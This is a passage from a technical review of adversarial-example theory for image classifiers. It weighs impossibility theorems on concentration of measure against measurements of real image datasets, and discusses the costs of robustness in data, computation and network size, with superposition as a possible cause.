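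Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version, in which the critical budget shrinks by a factor of √n, but its proof uses the relation between the two norms in the wrong direction. The result would make ℓ∞ attacks highly effective in high dimensions, and a simple case contradicts it. Suppose a class has 3,072 independent coordinates drawn from a standard bell curve, and the classifier errs on the 1% of inputs whose first coordinate is highest. According to the stated result, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 reduces robust accuracy to 1% or less. But the attacker can shift the first coordinate by only 0.11, so robust accuracy is 98.7%. As with the cube, when a classifier relies on one coordinate, changing the others doesn't help an ℓ∞ attacker.

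Dohmatob supports the ℓ∞ version with a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the allowed perturbation grew, a network with 98% accuracy lost accuracy slowly at first and then quickly. Because the test covers only one network, it cannot establish a claim about all classifiers.

### Forcing a chosen wrong label

An attacker may want a particular wrong answer, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that in high dimensions, getting that answer need not be much harder than getting just any wrong answer, even if the region for "truck" is a small part of the cube.

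They keep the setting of Shafahi and colleagues and add one condition, that every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, where V₀ does not shrink as n grows. The attacker first needs enough distance to expand the target region to half the cube, and from there the usual argument takes over. With probability at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²), an image of one class lies within ε + ε₀ of the region for any chosen label, where

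ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

The extra distance ε₀ is 0.86 if the smallest region covers a tenth of the cube and 1.48 if it covers a thousandth, in any number of dimensions. A change with a root-mean-square size of about eight brightness steps per value has a length of about 1.8 in a 32×32 image and 12.3 in a 224×224 one. When V₀ is a tenth, adding ε₀ to that length multiplies the mean squared change by 2.2 in the smaller image and by 1.14 in the larger.

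Dohmatob had already noted that targeted attacks are a trivial extension, because the proof from the transport inequality works for any set, not just the error set. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues quantify how much more a targeted attack requires than an untargeted one and show that the difference becomes negligible.

Their condition on V₀ is a stronger assumption than it looks. They argue that a fixed lower limit is natural because the average region covers one part in m, where m is the number of labels, but the smallest region can be much smaller than the average. A classifier could give almost all static to one label and keep the others close to real photographs. If a label's region shrinks exponentially with n, then ε₀ grows like √n, as fast as the length of the images themselves, so it no longer becomes negligible by comparison. A classifier with a "don't know" label could give every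 other label such a region.

In experiments, making a network give a chosen wrong label took a moderately larger change to the image than causing any error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked their most robust networks on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images, and recorded the mean squared change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. At 64×64 pixels, targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the change that untargeted ones did. At 400×400, the ratio was lower for seeds (2.3) and food (2.6), but higher for the AI-generated images (3.9, up from 3.5). The absolute difference between targeted and untargeted attacks was smaller at 400×400 in all three collections.

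### What the theorems would mean for a match of concepts

If the true label of an image is the one people give it, a network's error set is the set of inputs it labels differently from people. The theorems of Mahloujifar and colleagues and of Dohmatob then apply directly to robust match. If natural images met their conditions with small distances, a network that mislabeled one photograph in a hundred would mislabel a slightly altered version of almost every photograph. Robust match would require the network to label all such images as people do, so good but imperfect ordinary match would not be enough.

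The results of Shafahi and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues hold for every way of labelling images, including people's own. If their conditions held at a small budget, almost every image would have another image within that budget that people would label differently. A network that copied people's labels exactly would still match them robustly, but its labels and theirs would both be unstable. Fawzi and colleagues also reason in the other direction, arguing that if human vision withstands small changes, no smooth generator with many latent numbers can describe natural images. In the same way, stable human labels would imply that the density U is very high for image classes.

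Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree share adversarial examples. For most images, one small change alters both classifiers' answers. The proof doesn't require either classifier to be a machine, so under the theorem's conditions an accurate network and a person would share many adversarial examples.

None of the five results concerns feature match, since they treat a classifier purely as a division of the space into regions.

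| Result | Condition that carries the weight | Definition of an adversarial example | Binds a perfect classifier? | Meaning for concepts if the condition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | No class has a high density anywhere in the cube | Corrupted instance | Yes | Human labels would also change close to almost every image |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with many latent numbers produces the images | Prediction change | Yes | The same, and people and accurate networks would share weak points |
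| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The distribution of inputs is concentrated | Error set | No, in the main version | Any appreciable disagreement with people would lie close to almost every input |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies the transport inequality with a small σ | Corrupted instance, within the original's class | No | The same, for each class on which the network errs |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Low density, and every label covers a fixed share of the cube | Corrupted instance, with a chosen label | Yes | Almost every image would lie close to every concept |

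## Do natural images meet the theorems' conditions?

In measurements so far, photographs do not appear to be spread out in the way the impossibility theorems require, at least for changes as small as those that fool networks.

### Estimating concentration from samples

For a classifier that errs on 5% of images, the theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* depends on the smallest ε-expansion of any set that contains 5% of images. If that expansion covers nearly all images, the classifier cannot be robust. If it covers only a fifth of them, the theorem allows the classifier to be robust on the other four fifths.

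Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the smallest expansion for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact distribution of images is unknown, so they estimated the probability of a set by counting the sample images in it. They couldn't compare every possible set, so they searched only simple ones, using the region outside T boxes for ℓ∞ changes and unions of T balls for ℓ2 changes. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as T and the number of samples grow, provided there are at least T⁴ samples.

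An error set that touches a dense cluster of images grows quickly when expanded, so Mahloujifar and colleagues designed their ℓ∞ search to keep errors away from such clusters. They ranked the training images by distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, kept the densest ones, grouped them into T clusters and drew a box around each. Everything outside the boxes became the error set. They adjusted the number of images kept until the error set had the required size. They then measured its expansion on test images and compared it with the best robust networks of the time. The ℓ∞ networks in the table are those of Mądry and colleagues.

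| Images and budget | Error set found | After expansion | Network's ordinary error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST with the ℓ∞ budget, the network was already close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration of measure could account for at most about 29 points of the network's 53% error rate under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason the networks are vulnerable.

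For ℓ2 changes to CIFAR-10 images, concentration is hardly a barrier to robustness. Expanding an error set by a distance of 0.49, close to the usual budget of 0.5, increased its share of the images from 5.14% to only 5.83%. A bell curve gives the same growth if images vary along one direction with a standard deviation of about 8. Differences in overall brightness of about 0.14 per pixel value would be enough to produce that spread.

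Apart from sampling error, these estimates can be wrong only by making the limit on robustness too tight, which happens if the search misses a set with a smaller expansion. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench now has a robust accuracy of 73.7%, above the 70.8% that the last row would allow. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the limit also loosens as a network's ordinary error rate falls.

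A more serious problem is that there may be no training method that can produce a classifier with the error set the search finds. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a classifier could be infeasible.

### Errors on images that people find ambiguous

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that the estimate ignores labels, so relabelling every image at random would leave it unchanged. In their example, two classes form two bell-curve clusters. The error set that expands least lies on the side of one cluster farthest from the other. Any sensible classifier gets those images right and makes its mistakes between the clusters, where an error set has close neighbours on both sides and expands more.

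To find out where real classifiers make mistakes, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They scored each image as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

If 60% of people choose the official label "cat" and 30% choose "dog", the score is 0.7. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that the leading robust networks got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over all test images was below 0.1.

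Zhang and Evans then repeated the search, but accepted only error sets with an average score of at least 0.17. For a network that errs on 8% of images, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. The new limit is less firm than one based on concentration alone, because it assumes that future networks will err on similarly ambiguous images.

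Ambiguous images explain little of the networks' weakness, although they give a network no single human answer to match when people are split between, say, "cat" and "dog". When Zhang and Evans let a robust network decline to answer on the 2% of images with the highest scores, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Declining 2% of images could not have raised it above 60.7%, so almost all the remaining failures were on images that people mostly agree on.

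### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, assumed that a robust classifier exists and asked what the data must then look like. Their answer uses localized distributions. A class is localized if almost all of its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. Formally, some set contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and has a volume of at most C·exp(−nε), where C is a constant.

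Pal and colleagues prove that if a classifier's error rate under ℓ2 attacks of size ε is at most δ, at least one class must be localized, with C equal to the volume of that class's acceptance region. If the K classes are equally common, all of them must be localized, with Kδ in place of δ and C equal to the volume of the largest acceptance region. In general, though, not every class has to be localized. If 95% of the images show dogs and the rest show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is 95% accurate under any attack, however the cat images are distributed.

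The proof treats images as points in a ball B of radius 1. Let A be the region the classifier labels "dog". A picture of a dog is safe only if every point within ε of it also lies in A. Let A⁻ be the set of safe points, so its ε-expansion fits inside A.

The Brunn–Minkowski theorem, which earlier limited the volume of a set of midpoints, also gives the least amount by which a set grows when it expands. The nth root of a volume behaves like a width, and expanding a set by ε adds at least ε times the width of B. Therefore

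Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(B)^(1/n)

Since A lies inside B, we can replace Vol(B) with Vol(A) and rearrange:

Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · Vol(A)

With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the safe points fill less than one part in 10^140 of the region labelled "dog". If the classifier is robust on dogs, nearly all pictures of dogs must lie in that tiny part.

This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because Pal and colleagues assume that no image lies within ε of the edge of the ball, so that attacks cannot move an image outside it. That assumption alone confines every class to a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the full volume. The theorem adds something only where a label's region is itself much smaller than the ball.

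Many photographs contain pure black or white pixels, so they lie on the edge of the cube of possible images. Without the assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose two classes evenly fill the two halves of the cube, divided by whether the first pixel's value is above one half. A classifier that checks this value is robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1 on 80% of inputs, even though neither class is localized.

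Pal and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a robust classifier. Suppose each class has a core set that contains all but a share δ of the class, and at most a share s of the class lies within 2ε of any other class's core. Then a classifier that labels each point within ε of exactly one core with that core's class has an error rate under attack of at most δ + s. The proof uses only the separation between the cores, not their volumes, though small volumes help by leaving room for gaps between them.

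In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of the north pole of a high-dimensional sphere. Its density rises so steeply towards the pole that its points' distances from the pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary between them is robust, since an attack of size 0.01 succeeds on only 10% of the first class and practically none of the second. Concentration of measure puts almost all of the second class near the equator, away from the boundary. The sphere version of the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing here, because the first class has no maximum density.

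### How small a part of the cube do photographs fill?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localization in three collections: photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and AI-generated images (ResynthDB). For each class, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and then the remaining directions at right angles to those. They drew the smallest box along these directions that contained every image of the class, and calculated

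λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n

The box then has volume exp(−λn), and the geometric mean of its side lengths is exp(−λ), compared with 1 for the full cube. The table gives the average λ over the classes in each collection.

| Collection | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

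For VegSeed at 32×32, the box's average side is 0.45, so across 3,072 dimensions the box fills only about one part in 10^1,067 of the cube. At 96×96, the average side is 0.054. It probably shrinks because neighbouring pixels are more alike in a larger version of the same picture, so the images hardly vary in most directions.

A class that fits in such a box must reach a density of at least exp(λn) somewhere. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put this into the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. With γ for the mean squared change per pixel value, ε²/n, the theorem guarantees success for an attacker on at least this share of the class:

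1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π√(nγ))

The guarantee is positive only if πγ is roughly λ or more. When λ is 0.80, γ must be above about 0.25, a mean squared change large enough to turn any image into uniform grey. The attacks that fool real networks typically need a γ of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, or 2.5 to 0.25 brightness steps per value. The theorem starts to apply at a γ about 2,500 to 250,000 times larger than these attacks need. For VegSeed at 96×96, the threshold is 0.93, and the largest possible γ is 1.

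The boxes, however, are built from artificial data. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96×96 image has 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They call this a "numerical device" and do not claim that the copies represent the whole class. New photographs of the same seeds would probably fall outside the box in many directions.

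Even so, the conclusion would change only if the boxes were far too small. Doubling every side reduces λ by ln 2, or 0.69. For VegSeed at 32×32, that leaves λ at 0.11 and the threshold at about 0.034, still 340 times larger than 10⁻⁴. For the theorem to guarantee anything at 10⁻⁴, the average side would have to be longer than 0.999.

The boxes provide much less evidence about whether the classes are separated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimated λ for each whole collection. For ResynthDB at 32×32, it was 1.17, compared with an average of 1.28 for single classes, so the sides of a class's box are about 90% as long as those of the box around the whole collection. Most of the localization is common to all the images, and the boxes of different classes may overlap heavily. Localization makes the cube theorem's guarantee vacuous, but a robust classifier also needs gaps between the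 classes.

Localization does not affect every impossibility theorem. The smooth generator of Fawzi and colleagues makes images from 100 latent numbers. These images fill no volume in the cube, yet their theorem still applies. Gaps between classes are a greater problem for that theorem. A smooth generator can change any of its images gradually into any other, so if it makes both cats and dogs, it must also make images on the border between them or images that are neither.

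### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four collections to the closest training image with a different label. Two of the collections were SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

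| Collection | Smallest gap from test to training images | Smallest gap between training images | Largest change the gaps leave room for | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.368 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. A robust classifier needs a gap between classes of at least twice the perturbation budget, and all four collections meet this condition. On CIFAR-10, the gap is wide enough to allow changes of up to 27 brightness steps, while the usual budget is eight.

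Yang and colleagues prove that if whole classes, not just samples of them, are at least 2r apart, then some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change of up to r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image that moves by less than r stays less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others. The classifier can also be smooth. Its scores are the distances to the classes divided by r, so moving an image changes each score by at most the distance moved divided by r.

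As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they measured distances between sampled images, not between whole classes. Samples pass this test easily because two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 values. Most CIFAR-10 images with different labels would probably be about as far apart if the labels were random. The result shows that few images of different classes are nearly identical, but it does not show that the classes form coherent regions with empty space between them.

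We also cannot label a new image from the gaps alone. The robust classifier in the proof requires the distance from that image to every image that could belong to a class, but a training set contains only a few thousand of them.

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained had the same problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of training images under attack but only 44% of test images. Its boundary was robust around the training images, as the gaps between classes allow, but this robustness did not extend to new images. With another robust training method, they tried adding dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. This raised accuracy under attack on test images from 48.6% to 52.3% and reduced the difference between training and test accuracy from 42.7 points to 26.5. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute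 the loss of accuracy in robust networks to current training methods and not to the data.

### When the most accurate classifier is robust

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may not be the most accurate one. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every input its most probable label, so no classifier makes fewer errors. Whether it is also robust depends on the data.

In a simple example, two classes differ in two directions. In the first direction, their averages are 6 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the averages are only 0.02 apart, but each class has a standard deviation of 0.001. The optimal classifier relies mainly on the second direction because the classes overlap less there, so a change of about 0.011 in that direction flips its answer for a typical input. A classifier that ignores the second direction errs on about one input in 740, but flipping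 its answer for a typical input takes a change of 3. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves that something similar can happen in a many-dimensional bell-curve model. The optimal classifier there is very accurate but errs on at least half of all inputs under attack, while a classifier that first projects the data onto fewer dimensions has a robustness guarantee.

Nobody can calculate the optimal classifier for real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss, in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2021), built collections of realistic images for which it can be calculated. According to *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), they had earlier shown how to generate such images from a mixture of bell curves, each of which varies mainly in a few directions. The mixture's formula gives the probability of any image, and comparing these probabilities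 between classes gives the optimal label.

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* derives conditions on the data under which the optimal classifier is provably robust against any attack, even in high dimensions. Richardson and Weiss also tested support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in a version that compares an input with stored training examples by distance. These machines consistently learned a robust classifier from the same data, and the same trend appeared on real images. They worked with as many dimensions as any other classifier of those images, so high dimensionality alone does not make a trained classifier vulnerable to attack.

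The impossibility theorems are valid, and they apply to inputs that meet their conditions, such as the noisy versions of a photograph. But measurements show that natural images fall so far short of those conditions that the theorems cannot rule out a robust classifier or explain why tiny changes fool networks. The measurements don't prove that a robust classifier exists either, because nobody has measured the gaps between whole classes.

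Localization can also make adversarial examples possible. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole input space, but can have them if the data leave parts of it empty. Accuracy on photographs doesn't constrain how a classifier labels the empty space around them. That space allows for a robust classifier, but a classifier that labels every photograph correctly can also make errors there, a tiny step away from each one.

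## Could robust classifiers exist and still be out of reach of training?

Classes of photographs are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but training still has to find it with limited examples, computing time and network size. For each of these three resources, theorists have found a setting in which robustness requires far more of it than ordinary accuracy does.

### The cost in examples

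*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple model in which each of two classes forms a bell-curve cluster in d dimensions. One example can be enough to train an accurate classifier, but a classifier that also withstands ℓ∞ changes needs about √d times as many. This larger requirement holds for every training algorithm and every kind of classifier.

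Suppose each input has 10,000 values, which average +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern for the first class and in the reverse pattern for the second. Each value also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 5. If we knew the pattern, we could multiply each value by the matching +1 or −1, add up the results, and use the sign of the total to identify the class. The total would average 10,000 for the first class and −10,000 for the second, with a standard deviation of 500. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.5 can change the total by at most 5,000, which is too little to change its sign.

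If we have only one example, we can use its values as the weights. The total still averages about 10,000, now with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier gets roughly one new input in 20,000 wrong. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is about 4 instead of 1. The attacker can exploit the noise too, so the same shift of 0.5 now changes the total by about 20,000 and flips nearly every answer.

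Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight to 1. The attack then changes the total by only about 5,800, and the classifier is robust again. In general, one example is enough for accuracy if the noise is no larger than about the fourth root of d. The number of examples needed to average the noise away grows with the square of the noise, so at that limit it grows as √d.

For images, √d is 55 at 32×32 pixels and 388 at 224×224. Schmidt and colleagues also found a gap of this kind in experiments on popular image datasets, and they suggest that it explains at least part of the difficulty of training robust networks. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was far more robust on its training images than on new ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

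More data has helped. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, seven in eight of them made by image generators. A shortage of examples is therefore an obstacle, but money and good image generators can reduce it.

### The cost in computation

More training examples do not help if no feasible procedure can learn a robust classifier from them. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a two-class task for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can find one. An algorithm in this model has access only to averages of chosen quantities over the data, each with a small error. Much of machine learning fits this description, because each step of ordinary training adjusts the network by an average over many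 examples.

A task can be this hard if the classes differ in only one hidden direction of a high-dimensional space. In every other direction, both classes follow the same bell curve. Along the hidden direction, they have the same average and spread and differ only in the finer shape of their distributions. Anyone who knew this direction could separate the classes by a wide margin, but it is hard to find. A query gives almost no information unless it tests a direction close to the hidden one, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension.

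Adding one number to each input turns such a task into one with adversarial examples. The number reveals the label, but its value differs only slightly between classes. Training now reaches perfect accuracy by using that number, and an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to ignore the number, so training one means solving the original, intractable task.

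In the follow-up *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened both halves of the result. The robust classifier for their new task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs. They also proved that learning the task is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption, so the hardness result no longer depends on the statistical query model.

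These tasks prove that a robust classifier can exist and still be unlearnable in practice. Their designers built them to be hard, so they are not evidence that classifying photographs is such a task. Adversarially trained classifiers label about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, so classifying photographs is at least not hard in this extreme sense.

### The cost in network size

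Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit noisy training labels. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of dimensions and p the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the network. Some randomness in the labels is unpredictable, so a network can fit them more closely than that randomness allows only by memorising part of it. Bubeck and Sellke proved that such a network has a slope of at least the order of

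√(nd/p)

The slope here is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. A network with a steep slope can change its answer after a tiny change to the input.

A model can fit n labels with roughly n parameters, but its slope is then at least of order √d, where d is the input dimension. To fit them with a slope that does not grow with d, it needs roughly n × d parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 154 million parameters instead of 50,000. For 1.2 million ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels, it is about 180 billion.

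The proof uses concentration of measure in a new way. If inputs satisfy an isoperimetric condition, a function with slope at most L takes values at random inputs that mostly lie within about L/√d of their average. To fit noise, the function has to be higher where the noise is positive and lower where it is negative. The probability that one fixed function does this by chance is at most about exp(−k·nd/L²), where k depends on how closely it must fit. A network with p parameters can represent, in effect, about exp(p) different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

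The bound describes how the required size scales, but it is too weak to constrain real image networks directly. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, in which the slope is at least √(nd/p) divided by 512 and by some further factors. With as many parameters as examples and 3,072 dimensions, this lower bound is at most 0.11. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.41 apart, so a function already needs a slope of about 1.41 to go from −1 at one to 1 at the other.

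The factor d also depends entirely on the isoperimetric condition. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that condition and gets a weaker bound for arbitrary data, of order √(n/p), which about n parameters can satisfy. Neither bound applies to a network that does not fit the noise in the labels.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the best robust networks were not limited by their size. Before 2024, a type of network with 267 million parameters held the record for accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and its accuracy under attack was about one point higher.

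### Features that share space

Theorems about size treat a network as a formula with p adjustable numbers. Research on superposition looks at what happens inside a network when it stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. For example, ResNet-18, a common network, computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 internal numbers.

In the simplest picture, each feature has a direction in the space of internal numbers. The network represents an input by adding up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. It then measures a feature by projecting the sum onto that feature's direction. With aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, a vector of length 1, the reading for feature j is

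aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The second part is interference, which vanishes if the directions are at right angles to one another. But a space of m dimensions can have only m such directions.

In a task with four classes, A to D, each input consists of four numbers, the evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Suppose the network has only two internal numbers and stores A − B in the first and C − D in the second. It uses the first number as its score for A and the negative of that number as its score for B, and does the same with the second number for C and D.

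| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original input | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Network's reading | **0.60** | −0.60 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Network's reading | 0.52 | −0.52 | **0.54** | −0.54 |

The attacker changes no value by more than 0.04. A still has the most evidence, but the network answers C because the extra evidence for B cancels evidence for A inside the network, even though B is irrelevant to the choice between A and C. A network with four internal numbers would have answered correctly. The compressed network also does well on ordinary inputs if A and B rarely occur together.

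The effect grows with the number of features. If a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions, vᵢ · vⱼ, is at least about 0.2 in size. With overlaps of 0.2, three unrelated features at full strength change the reading of another feature by at most 0.6, and usually by less because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. But an attacker can choose the sign of each change so that the effects add up. Shifting the other 99 features by 0.05 each then moves the reading by 0.99, about as much as if the feature itself had gone from absent to fully present. Many small changes add up in the same way in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear sum.

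If superposition causes adversarial examples, a network could learn the same features as people and still detect them incorrectly after a small change to the input, because its representations of those features overlap.

### Testing superposition as a cause

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in both directions on small networks. Each network had to compress 100 features into 20 internal dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely present, such a network learns to store more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis could therefore control superposition by changing how often features occurred. They trained 30 networks with different feature frequencies and attacked each with input changes of 10% of the average input's length. The attacks damaged the reconstruction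 more when the network stored more features per dimension, except for a dip where it stored features in opposite pairs.

They then trained the same kinds of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. For data with the same frequencies, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. The robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

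In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used a task like the four-class example, in which the correct answer after any change is known exactly. They calculated from the directions of the features which change to the input should be most effective. It pointed in almost the same direction as the changes that a standard attack found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

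The experiment also suggests one reason why the same attack often fools several networks. When features occurred independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When features had a strong pattern of occurring together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks carried over.

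Evidence from image networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network, so they tested only whether robustness affects it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of ResNet-18 versions that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild this activity from a few features at a time, and it should do worse when more features share the space. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis know of no other explanation, but the activity of the robust networks may simply vary in fewer directions. That would also make it easier to rebuild, but it would mean more crowding.

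Stevinson and colleagues controlled the crowding directly by training vision transformers, a common kind of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They measured how far each successful attack pushed the image towards every class except the original and the one the network ended up choosing, then compared this with the pattern predicted from the interference between classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

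Crowding can also arise without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions a network effectively used from 29 to 6 by strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Attacks still succeeded on the CIFAR-10 network with ten dimensions for ten classes, but interference between classes correlated only weakly with what those attacks did. The network may be vulnerable because features interfere in earlier layers, which this test does not measure, or for some other reason. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but they have not shown that it is necessary. Neither paper measures how much of an ordinary image network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

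### Do larger images make robustness harder?

Shafahi and colleagues proved that robustness need not get harder as images get larger, though it should if high dimensionality were the root of the problem. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. If every possible classifier of the original digits can be attacked within an ℓ2 distance of ε on some share of images, then every classifier of the enlarged digits can be attacked within bε on at least the same share, and the converse also holds.

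The length of an enlarged image is b times that of the original, so the limit stays the same relative to the image. This is because a classifier for small digits can also classify enlarged ones if each block is first averaged back into one pixel. Averaging divides the length of any change by at least b, so an attacker has to make a change at least b times as long as on the small image, however many pixels the enlarged image has.

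Without adversarial training, networks trained on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than networks trained on the originals. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to "the weakness of the training process", because the limit for the best possible classifier had not changed. With adversarial training, the distance that networks tolerated doubled when the images grew from 28×28 to 56×56 pixels, and doubled again at 112×112, as the theorem allows.

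Shafahi and colleagues also compared two image datasets with almost the same number of dimensions, the 56×56 digits (3,136) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

Unlike enlarged digits, real photographs gain detail at higher resolution, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three image collections, four sizes, four network designs and four training methods or defences. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded.

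The table shows the most robust network at each size. It gives the typical change (the root mean square), measured in brightness steps out of 255. I left out the intermediate sizes.

| Collection | Typical change at 64×64 | Typical change at 400×400 | Fall in mean squared change | Growth in ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 15 times | 1.6 times |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6 times | 2.6 times |
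| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.4 | 23 times | 1.3 times |

The attacks became much fainter as the images grew. Their total ℓ2 length increased slightly, but only because a 400×400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one. To stay equally visible, they would have had to become 6.25 times as long.

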